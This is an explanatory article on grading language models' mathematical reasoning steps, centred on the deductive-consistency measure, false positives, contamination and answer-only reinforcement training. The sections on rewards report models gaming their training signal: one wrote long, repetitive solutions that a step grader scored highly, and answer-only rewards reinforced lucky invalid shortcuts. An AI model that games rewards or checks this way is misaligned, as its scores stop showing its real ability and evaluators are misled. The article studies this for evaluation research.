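# Deductive consistency: testing a language model's reasoning steps on new school mathematics problems

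## Premises, reasoning steps and final answers

Deductive consistency measures how reliably a language model gets from one step of a solution to the next. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a mathematics problem, it usually attempts a solution. Most tests grade only the final answer. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, proposed deductive consistency as a way to grade the earlier steps too.

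### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues. They placed eight solved problems, with the steps written out, before a new problem, and the model imitated the format. In their opening example, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved example gave only an answer, but when the solved example included its steps, the model wrote that 3 apples remained and that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. For the largest models they tested, written steps more than doubled accuracy on one set of school word problems.

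Wei and colleagues left open the separate question of whether the written steps produced the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish between faithful and valid chains. A chain is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and agree with one another and with the conclusion. An experimenter can test faithfulness by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. The paper cites work in which answers stayed the same after substantial edits to the steps. Deductive consistency is about the text of the solution, so it bears on validity much more directly than on faithfulness.

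### Benchmarks and answer keys

A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and stressed a third part, the ability the score is meant to measure.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with roughly 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

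*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The problems are difficult even for people. On a sample of 20, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

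Both benchmarks use final-answer scoring. In MATH, for instance, the model must put its answer inside a box command. A program reads the box's contents, ignores spaces and missing units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and compares the result with the answer key. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the two match. The method is popular, and no person has to read the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Accuracy remains the most common metric for mathematics, according to the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

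Every problem in GSM8K and MATH comes with a full worked solution, but a model's score depends only on its final answer. This is a little odd, because it was already clear in 2021 that reasoning steps affected the answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model trained to write out its solutions got 20.6% of answers right, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer alone. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite on MATH, whose problems are harder: models did worse if they generated steps first. But the same models improved when they were given part of a correct solution. Testing deductive consistency also relies on giving a model the start of a correct solution.

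### One problem in three steps

One of the sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print goes like this. Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, with two dozen in each batch, and 16 people share the cookies equally. How many does each person eat? The solution has three steps:

1. 4 × 2 = 8, so Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies.
2. 8 × 12 = 96, so she bakes 96 cookies.
3. 96 ÷ 16 = 6, so each person eats 6.

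A premise is a statement that the solver may take as given. The problem states several (four batches, two dozen in each, 16 people, equal shares) and leaves one unstated, that a dozen is 12. An inference is the move from premises to a conclusion. A conclusion can serve as a premise for a later step. For example, "8 dozen" is the conclusion of the first step and a premise of the second. Each step that derives a new value from earlier ones is a hop. The answer, 6, is three hops from the original problem, or two for a solver who already has "8 dozen".

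A step is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. That is the logician's definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates with an argument about toasters. Its two premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and it concludes that every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid, though its premises are absurd and its conclusion is false. (For Beth's cookies, "has to be true" takes the rules of arithmetic for granted.)

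Suppose a solver makes a mistake in the first step and writes 4 × 2 = 9. The second step is then 9 × 12 = 108. This step is valid, since 9 dozen cookies would be 108 cookies, but its result is false, because Beth baked 96. The third step, 108 ÷ 16 = 6.75, is also valid, and its result is also false. One mistake has produced three wrong numbers. The second and third are propagated errors, which are wrong values that follow correctly from an earlier wrong value.

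Invalid reasoning can also produce a correct answer. Suppose another solver sees "four batches" and "two dozen", adds 4 and 2, and gets the correct answer of 6 cookies per person. The step is invalid because there is no reason the sum of these numbers should equal the number of cookies per person, and the solver has ignored the 16 people. Final-answer scoring gives this solution full marks and gives the solution with the single slip none.

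If the premises are true and every step is valid, the final answer must be true. So if the answer key is right, a wrong final answer means there was a mistake in a step or in the reading of the problem. (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors.) But a right final answer does not guarantee that the steps are valid.

Real solutions contain propagated errors like the one in the invented example. Pandey and colleagues show a solution by Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to a problem about a boy who collects model trains. The model correctly worked out that he had received 1,136 trains, then doubled this to 2,268 instead of 2,272. It then added 1,136 and 2,268 correctly, but the total of 3,404 was wrong because of the doubling error.

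A logician would call that last step valid, but a grading prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tells the grader to mark a step incorrect if it rests on an earlier error. Both conventions are defensible. They give different counts of "correct steps" for the same solution, so such counts mean little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

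### What a final-answer score leaves out

A final-answer score does not measure whether the reasoning steps were valid. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to judge solutions, they labeled a solution correct if its final answer was correct, and acknowledged that some of these solutions would have reached the answer through flawed reasoning. Solutions with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step are false positives. Their measured frequency depends on who checks the steps and how strictly.

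The score also cannot show whether the model remembered the problem. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, where benchmark problems are posted, often with their solutions. To test for this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem selection from MATH. The model reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. In one example, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the rest of the question, about perfect powers and 2²⁴, and solved it.

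On a newer set of problems, from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly. The contrast is hard to explain unless MATH problems were in its training data. Its MATH score is therefore poor evidence that it could have solved those problems without prior exposure, though it might have. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents strong evidence that parts of MATH and GSM8K were in the training data of four other small models. The evidence for GSM8K disappears in a version of the problems that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators.

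Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a model that has seen the test problem itself from one that has seen many problems of the same kind. They suggest that after a model has seen three GSM8K-style questions, a fourth may still take real reasoning, but after ten thousand, the next may only require completing a familiar pattern. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a remembered answer useless but does much less to stop a model from relying on a remembered method.

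Finally, the score does not show which step of a failed solution went wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with wrong answers from the model LaMDA. In 46%, the chain of thought was nearly right, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. All 50 score zero, although someone trying to improve the model would want to treat the two groups differently. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can locate errors. The model is given a problem and a numbered solution, and has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Asking for only the earliest error avoids the dispute over how to grade the steps that build on it.

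### Where deductive consistency came from

Atharva Pandey, Kshitij Dubey, Rahul Sharma and Amit Sharma, all of Microsoft Research India, described the measure in April 2025. They presented a version at a workshop on reasoning and planning at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They started from an unexplained finding in earlier studies that models lose accuracy when someone changes the numbers in a familiar school problem, even though the problem becomes no harder.

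They compared a model with an ideal deductive reasoner, which draws correct conclusions from any set of premises, however many steps the conclusions take. For example, a tester could change the problem about Beth's cookies to five batches and 12 people, so that neither remembering the old answer, 6, nor adding the first two numbers, which now gives 7, produces the right answer. The tester would then give the model the correct first step, that Beth bakes 10 dozen cookies, and check whether it gets 120 cookies one hop later and 10 cookies per person two hops later.

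Pandey and colleagues varied how many correct steps they supplied and how far ahead they checked, so they could measure separately how well a model copes with a longer list of premises and how well it carries an inference over several hops. They concluded that the hops were the main source of trouble on school problems. The check compares values, so a model that mistakenly wrote 130 cookies and then correctly divided by 12 would fail at both hops, though only one of its steps was invalid.

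The abstract's opening claim goes beyond what the paper's main experiment tests. The claim is that frontier models (the most capable at the time) "can still struggle on high school math" when the problems are new. But the main test used altered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and a second test used artificial chains of sums and differences. Neither used MATH, the benchmark with actual high-school problems. The main test covered six open models, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) anyone can download. The largest had 72 billion parameters, a rough guide to its size. The introduction cites GPT-4 as a frontier model that lost accuracy on altered problems, but that result comes from earlier studies.

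So the experiment is evidence about mid-sized open models on grade-school problems in early 2025. Stronger models already existed then, and the best models have improved a lot since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, names OpenAI's o4-mini as the best model of May 2025. On the platform's current tests, o4-mini has an estimated score of 17.6%, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

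## Correct answers reached through invalid steps

Adding 4 and 2 to get Beth's 6 cookies per person is an invented example, but language models do make similar mistakes, and they make them often on hard problems. The best evidence comes from two studies in which people read solutions with correct final answers and looked for faults in the steps. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied open models from 2024. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model in detail and tested four of the leading models of September 2025.

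### How a wrong derivation ends in the right answer

Sometimes an error does not change the final answer. One problem in Wang and colleagues' study asked for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Competition problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. Mang and colleagues describe a case where the correct probability is 7/22 and a faulty method gives 9/20, so m + n is 29 in both cases.

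A model can also guess a pattern from small cases. To find the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a number triangle, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out some early rows and found that a value recurred. Both correctly concluded that the digits repeat, but neither proved it.

A model can also reach a correct answer by treating a special case as the general one. Suppose the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, solved for the coefficients (8, −8 and 1), and answered 17. It then checked that this quadratic stays within the limits, which proves that 17 is possible, but it never showed that no other allowed quadratic gives a larger total.

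Some solutions contain no argument. On one problem about sets, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven steps with headings about tasks such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but it didn't derive or simplify anything. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

Mang and colleagues sorted such faults into six types. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types, and four mathematically trained annotators then checked the solutions and revised the list.

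| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
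| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults are not equally serious, but a single false-positive rate counts them all the same. Many teachers would forgive a missing check that x is not zero, which is an example of the most common type, but nobody would accept cancelling the 6s.

### One lucky solution, line by line

Mang and colleagues print a solution to the following problem. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and then reflects it in the y-axis. Applying the process six times takes a point S₀ to S₆ = (−7, −1). Where was S₀?

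To go back from S₆ to S₅, a solver has to undo all three moves, last move first. Going back to S₀ this way takes 18 moves. The model made only six, because it treated each move as a complete step back.

| Move | Result | Model's label | What the point really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect in the y-axis | (7, −1) | S₅ | Partway from S₆ to S₅ |
| Shift down by 2 | (7, −3) | S₄ | Partway from S₆ to S₅ |
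| Reflect in the x-axis | (7, 3) | S₃ | S₅ |
| Reflect in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | S₂ | Partway from S₅ to S₄ |
| Shift down by 2 | (−7, 1) | S₁ | Partway from S₅ to S₄ |
| Reflect in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | S₀ | S₄ |

The model stopped at S₄ and called it S₀. The answer is still correct because applying the process twice takes any point (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and then back to (x, y), so S₀, S₂, S₄ and S₆ are all the same point. Nothing in the solution suggests that the model had noticed this.

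A small change to the problem would expose the mistake. If the process ran four times instead of six and ended at the same point, the same method would give (−7, 3), but the right answer would still be (−7, −1). Checking intermediate values, as deductive consistency does, exposes the mistake even in the original problem, because the model's S₅ is (7, −1) and the correct one is (7, 3).

A second model solved the same problem correctly, showing that two applications cancel out and concluding that S₀ = S₆. It then added an unnecessary check, in which it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) but continued as if it had written (7, 3). Mang and colleagues count this solution as a false positive too. Wang and colleagues might well have accepted it, because they let their annotators overlook minor errors that do not affect the answer. The false positive rates from the two studies are therefore not directly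 comparable.

### How often human graders find them

Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion. They used three sets of problems:

- 100 problems from MATH
- all 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999
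- 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at the level of mathematical olympiads

The models wrote up to 256 solutions per problem. In the simplest setup, called best-of-N, a separate scoring model picked one of the N solutions. The final-answer accuracy of the chosen solutions is the automatic accuracy. People then read the solutions with correct answers and rejected any with one of four kinds of error:

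- a jump in reasoning, where an essential step or calculation is missing
- a logical error, such as a misapplied theorem, an unjustified assumption or a contradiction
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, where the model misunderstands the problem or a mathematical idea

Logical errors were the most common. Human-graded accuracy, which counts only solutions with a correct answer and acceptable steps, was lower than automatic accuracy across the methods Wang and colleagues compared. They plot most of these gaps without giving the numbers, but they report exact rates for two small models on AIME. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

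| Model | Automatic accuracy | False positives among correct answers | Human-graded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 30.0% | 25.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 27.8% | 16.0% | 23.3% |

With 90 problems, this means the annotators rejected 7 of the first model's 27 correct answers and 4 of the second's 25. That leaves the second model with 21 acceptable solutions and the first with 20, although the first had more correct final answers. A difference of one problem is no reason to prefer the second model, but the reversal shows that false positives can be numerous enough to change a ranking.

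Harder problems produced more false positives. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was higher on AIME than on MATH, and highest on Omni-MATH. On AIME, the Llama models had higher rates than the mathematical models, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate than the smallest Qwen. False positives also tended to be longer than other solutions with correct answers. Length cannot fully explain them, because false positives were more frequent on Omni-MATH than on AIME even though they were shorter.

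Mang and colleagues' annotators found a similar pattern in two 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training. They rejected 14% of the correct answers on MATH, which is the closest of the four problem sets to ordinary school mathematics. The rate was 41% on AIME, 45% on the American Mathematics Competitions (the contests that lead up to AIME), and 53% on OlympiadBench, another olympiad-level set.

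Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models on 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid steps. Each leading model made one attempt at each problem, and people graded the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 29 correct answers, of which 4 were false positives (14%). The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini (48%). On one geometry problem, all four models ignored the different orders in which four points could lie on a line.

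These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because every selected question has a known shortcut to its answer. The o4-mini figure may also be too high because the model tended to give very brief solutions, which were difficult to check. But the differences between models are large, and the strongest of the four did best.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with brevity when they examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which works at length before writing a short solution. They found errors in only 2 of 69 write-ups with correct answers, and in both cases the longer working was correct. However, many write-ups left out too much for the annotators to check them properly.

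These hand-graded rates all describe models from 2024 and 2025, with none released in 2026. There is good reason to expect lower rates from the best current models on the same problems, since false positives become more common as problems get harder for the model.

### Why more attempts do not close the gap

Suppose that on each attempt at a problem, a model has probability s of reaching the correct answer by valid steps and probability l of reaching it by luck. If it keeps trying until its answer matches the key, the accepted solution is valid with probability s/(s + l). This probability does not depend on the number of attempts, because extra attempts produce valid and lucky solutions in the same proportion.

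*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that accuracy has a ceiling under any imperfect check, such as automatic tests run on code, however much computing power is available. Repeated sampling cannot lower the chance that the check will pass bad work.

A scoring model that reads the whole solution could in principle do better by choosing valid solutions over those that reach the correct answer through invalid steps. The scoring models in Wang and colleagues' experiments did not do this well enough to close the gap between automatic and human-graded accuracy, though both generally rose with more attempts. The same was true when a scoring model guided the search step by step. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that guided search can fall behind plain repeated sampling as the number of attempts grows, because the scoring models misrank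 solutions. That result comes from two older 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH.

Lucky answers inflate pass@N more than any other measure, because it counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the correct answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem validly (s = 0) but gets it right by luck 2% of the time. With one attempt, luck adds 2% to the expected score. With 256 attempts, the chance that the problem counts as solved is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%.

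This matters because researchers use pass@N to estimate how well a model could do with perfect selection among its attempts. Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N for the largest Qwen model on AIME. The gap between the two was wide under automatic grading, which suggests a lot of room for better selection, but it was considerably smaller under human grading.

Mang and colleagues measured the effect at a larger scale, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the steps. Their small model solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with valid steps at least once in 1,024 attempts. Counting only final answers would have raised that figure by 31.2 percentage points. Gemini was stricter than the human annotators, who accepted about a quarter of the solutions it rejected, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

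### Are miracle steps remembered answers?

A miracle step is unlikely to reach the correct answer by chance, because the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had access to the answer before it wrote any reasoning. To test this, they had it answer without writing any steps and collected its 64 most likely answers.

This list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives. If the AIME candidates were random, about 6% of the lists would include the correct answer.

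So the model often has some access to the answer without written reasoning, but it is less clear whether it remembers the answer. Mang and colleagues think memorization probably contributes, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Some of their examples look more like good estimates than memories. For a problem whose answer is 809, for instance, the list also includes 807, 808 and 810. Either way, the model can produce a correct answer that its written steps do not support.

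### What answer-only training rewards

Many recent models learn mathematics partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces invalid steps in a successful attempt as much as valid ones.

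Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem as a formula. Let v be the chance that an attempt's steps are valid, and ε the chance that invalid steps still lead to the correct answer. If valid steps always lead to the correct answer, the expected reward is v + ε(1 − v). With v = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.64, of which 0.04 comes from attempts with invalid steps. Training can raise the expected reward by making more of the reasoning valid or by making invalid steps more likely to reach the correct answer.

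In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training nevertheless improves the steps on average. They analyze GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for the group of attempts at the same problem, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ. Attempts with positive scores become more likely.

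Suppose valid attempts reach the correct answer with probability a and invalid ones with probability b. The average scores in a large group are then:

- valid attempts: (1 − v)(a − b)/σ
- invalid attempts: −v(a − b)/σ

If a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training favors valid reasoning. It is reasonable to assume that a is greater than b, because valid steps should lead to the correct answer more often than invalid ones.

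A numerical example shows how this fits with Ye and colleagues' concern. Let v = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The average reward is then 0.48 and σ is about 0.5. Valid attempts score +0.84 on average and invalid attempts score −0.56. But an invalid attempt that reaches the correct answer scores +1.04, the same as a valid attempt that does. Training therefore discourages invalid reasoning on average but still reinforces the particular shortcuts that produce correct answers.

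The effect of answer-only training depends on how many of the model's attempts are valid. If a problem is so hard that the model makes no valid attempts, every correct answer comes from invalid steps, and training can reinforce only those attempts. Answer-only training should therefore improve the steps on problems that a model can partly solve, but it may teach shortcuts on problems beyond the model's ability.

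The experimental results mostly support Wen and colleagues. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after answer-only training. Earlier researchers had noticed that untrained models catch up on pass@N when N is large enough, and some concluded that the training adds no new ability. When Wen and colleagues also required valid steps, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This suggests that the untrained model caught up through lucky answers. The evidence is weaker than human grading because an 8-billion-parameter model judged the steps, though the researchers spot-checked its judgments by hand.

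Ye and colleagues set out to show that answer-only rewards are not enough, but they also measured an improvement after answer-only training. Claude, acting as judge, found flaws in 26% of a Qwen model's correct answers before this training and in 8% after it. The drop is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the two figures come from different samples.

The comparison of the two small Qwen models on AIME is evidence for the other side. Oat-Zero, which was trained with a reward for the answer only, had 7 false positives against the other model's 4, and Wang and colleagues blame the reward. I would not put much weight on so small a difference, especially as the other model is related but was trained differently, and is not Oat-Zero before its training.

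*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model uses its chain of thought, by cutting the chain short and seeing whether the answer changes, and whether an outside checker can recover the answer from the chain alone. Training that rewarded only the final answer did not reliably improve either measure, and on 17 tasks the chains became less useful to the checker. The paper suggests that models can solve many of these tasks without a written chain, so training can raise accuracy without affecting what the chain contains. These tests measure something closer to faithfulness than to validity, so the results do not contradict Wen and colleagues.

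### Rewarding the steps as well

Models can also exploit rewards for good reasoning steps. When Ye and colleagues added scores from a step-grading model to the reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for answer-only training. They had more success when they used the step scores only to discard correct answers with doubtful steps before training on the rest. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the share of correct answers with flaws fell from 8% to 6%.

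Mang and colleagues replaced the answer-only reward with grades for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to grade solutions against it. With training on these grades, their model validly solved 62.6% of 2024 AIME problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for mistakes.

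The change is smaller in the human grades. Annotators found faulty steps in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the model trained only on answers, and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on the marking schemes. The second model produced more valid solutions (304 compared with 251), mainly because it got more answers right.

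## How deductive consistency is calculated

Pandey and colleagues build up their measure on a small logical system that involves no arithmetic. Every statement in it has the form X → Y, meaning that X leads to Y. There is one rule of inference, which logicians call transitivity: from W → X and X → Y, a reasoner may conclude W → Y. The example has seven premises:

A → B, B → C, B → D, C → F, D → F, E → F, F → G

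The task is to prove A → G. One correct proof goes through C:

1. A → B and B → C give A → C.
2. A → C and C → F give A → F.
3. A → F and F → G give A → G.

Another correct proof goes through D in the same way. No correct proof can go from A through E, because no premise has an arrow pointing to E.

### Marking every step

Suppose a model writes A → D, A → E and E → G, and concludes A → G. The conclusion is true, and the first step is correct, since A → B and B → D give A → D. The third is correct too, since E → F and F → G give E → G. But nothing supports A → E. The simplest score for the steps is the number of correct ones divided by the total, which here is 2/3. (Pandey and colleagues leave the conclusion out of the count. Including it would make the score 3/4.)

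A grader marking steps this way must be able to judge any statement a model might write. The grader accepts a statement if it is in the deductive closure of the premises, which contains the premises and everything the rules can derive from them. In the example, the closure has 16 members. Seven are the premises, and the other nine are A → C, A → D, A → F, A → G, B → F, B → G, C → G, D → G and E → G. Seven letters allow 42 arrows between different letters, so the 26 outside the closure, including A → E, are errors.

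Pandey and colleagues compare language models with an ideal deductive reasoner, which writes only statements in the closure and can eventually derive any of them.

Pandey and colleagues' formal definition counts a step as correct if it follows from the premises and the model's own earlier steps, so this first version of the measure accepts propagated errors. Suppose a model wrongly writes B → E and then combines it with A → B to get A → E. Under this definition, B → E is wrong but A → E is correct, even though A → E cannot be derived from the premises.

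Such a rule is harder to apply to arithmetic because, in classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. If a model writes 4 × 2 = 9 and the grader accepts that as a premise, then strictly speaking anything the model writes afterwards follows. The arrow system avoids this problem because its statements cannot be negated.

### Supplying the first steps

Next, the tester takes the first k steps of a correct proof, called the prefix, and adds them to the premises. With a language model, Pandey and colleagues put these steps at the start of the model's answer, so that it continues as if it had written them itself.

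In the example, Pandey and colleagues imagine a system that is given a prefix of one step, A → C, and continues with A → E and A → G. Half of its own steps are correct. With a prefix of two steps, A → C and A → F, the system only has to write A → G, so all of its own steps are correct. The score doubles only because the prefix now supplies A → F, the step that the system got wrong.

This generally happens when the score averages over all the remaining steps. For example, a model might get the next step right 90% of the time, the one after that 80% of the time, and so on down to 50% for the fifth, regardless of prefix length. On five-step problems, it would score as follows.

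| Steps supplied | Steps left | Average over the steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |

The average rises with the number of premises because a longer prefix leaves fewer of the distant steps, where the model does worst. This makes the extra premises seem to help, although by construction they have no effect on the model. Pandey and colleagues call this right censoring, a statistical term for observations that stop too early, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

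Their remedy is to fix how far ahead they check. Deductive consistency therefore depends on the length of the prefix, k, and on a second number, l, for the hops:

DedCons(k, l) = (number of problems on which step k + l + 1 is correct) ÷ (number of problems)

The extra 1 is needed because the formula numbers hops from zero, so l = 0 means the first step after the prefix. This step is Hop 1 in the paper's results tables, which number hops from one. The table below also numbers hops from one and shows the altered version of Beth's cookies, with five batches and 12 people.

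| Prefix | Hop 1 (l = 0) | Hop 2 (l = 1) | Hop 3 (l = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 10 dozen | 120 cookies | 10 each |
| "10 dozen" (k = 1) | 120 cookies | 10 each | |
| "10 dozen", "120 cookies" (k = 2) | 10 each | | |

The number of premises given to the model increases down each column, and the distance increases from left to right along each row, with the other quantity held fixed in each case. The top-right cell is the ordinary final-answer test.

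A problem with n steps gives n(n + 1)/2 checks, so a three-step problem gives six. Pandey and colleagues consider this an advantage because a small set of problems can supply many tests. But the checks in each row are not independent, since they all come from the same text.

The score for each hop is an average over the prefixes. A three-step problem has no fourth hop, so the scores for distant hops come only from longer problems. The calculation excludes any hop with fewer than about a fifth as many samples as the first hop.

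Averaging instead over hops for each prefix length can bring back the censoring problem, because a school problem with a long prefix has only a few hops left. The artificial problems that Pandey and colleagues wrote for their second test avoid this because there are ten for every combination of 1 to 12 supplied steps and 1 to 12 hops, 1,440 in all.

### Using a single reference solution

A program can easily check any statement in the arrow system, but school word problems are much harder to check this way. Pandey and colleagues write in the abstract of a later workshop version that the ideal evaluation needs an "oracle" that can verify any conclusion a model might draw. With arithmetic, infinitely many conclusions follow from a problem's premises. For example, from four batches of two dozen cookies, one can derive the total, twice the total, half the total, and so on.

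The practical version of the measure needs only one correct solution, the reference solution. For the altered problems, a program calculates its values from the new numbers. The formula becomes:

DedCons(k, l) = (number of problems on which the model's solution contains step k + l + 1 of the reference solution) ÷ (number of problems)

The two formulas look alike but can give very different results. With a complete proof system, the grader checks whether each of the model's steps is correct, whereas with a reference solution, the grader looks for each reference step in the model's solution. The table below gives both scores for four proofs of A → G, using A → C, A → F, A → G as the reference and counting the conclusion as a step.

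| Proof | Share of its steps that are correct | Share of the reference steps it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A → C, A → F, A → G | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| A → D, A → F, A → G | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| A → C, A → E, A → F, A → G | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| A → D, A → E, E → G, A → G | 3/4 | 1/3 |

The second proof is entirely correct, but because it goes through D, it loses a third of its marks. Pandey and colleagues use it to illustrate the bias in their measure. The measure has the opposite fault on the third proof, which contains the false statement A → E but still gets full marks because the grader only looks for statements that are in the reference.

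For a school problem, the grader looks for the values of named quantities, which are listed with the reference solution. A second language model, the extractor, reads the tested model's solution and copies out the value of each listed quantity. It is instructed not to calculate anything itself and to return "None" for any quantity that does not appear.

One of the examples in those instructions is about Hillary, who sells six crafts at $15 each, receives an extra $5 from a customer, and deposits $12 in the bank. The solution calculates $90 from sales, then $95 with the extra money, and finally $83 left after the deposit. Another solver might combine the extra $5 and the $12 deposit into a net reduction of $7, and calculate 90 − 7 = 83. This solution is also valid, but it doesn't include the $95, so the extractor should return "None" for that quantity.

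The formula treats a missing value as a failure, but it is less clear how Pandey and colleagues treated missing values in practice. A sentence in their appendix mentions filtering out some responses but breaks off before describing them.

### Coverage

A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference can score lower, so Pandey and colleagues also report coverage, which they describe in words as the expected proportion of the reference solution's variables that the model infers. For the alternative solution to Hillary's problem, coverage would be 2/3, because it contains two of the reference's three derived values.

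Their printed formula is different. It takes the quantities that appear in both solutions and divides by the number in the model's solution:

Coverage = (quantities in both solutions) ÷ (quantities in the model's solution)

Pandey and colleagues sum the numerators and denominators separately over all problems, then divide. The extractor looks only for quantities in the reference solution. If it supplied the list of the model's quantities, every quantity in that list would be in both solutions, and the formula would always give 1. For Hillary's problem, it would find $90 and $83 but not the −$7, so coverage would be 2/2. The published coverage figures are below 1, so they cannot come from using the formula with that list. They probably follow the description in words, which divides by the number of quantities in the reference solution.

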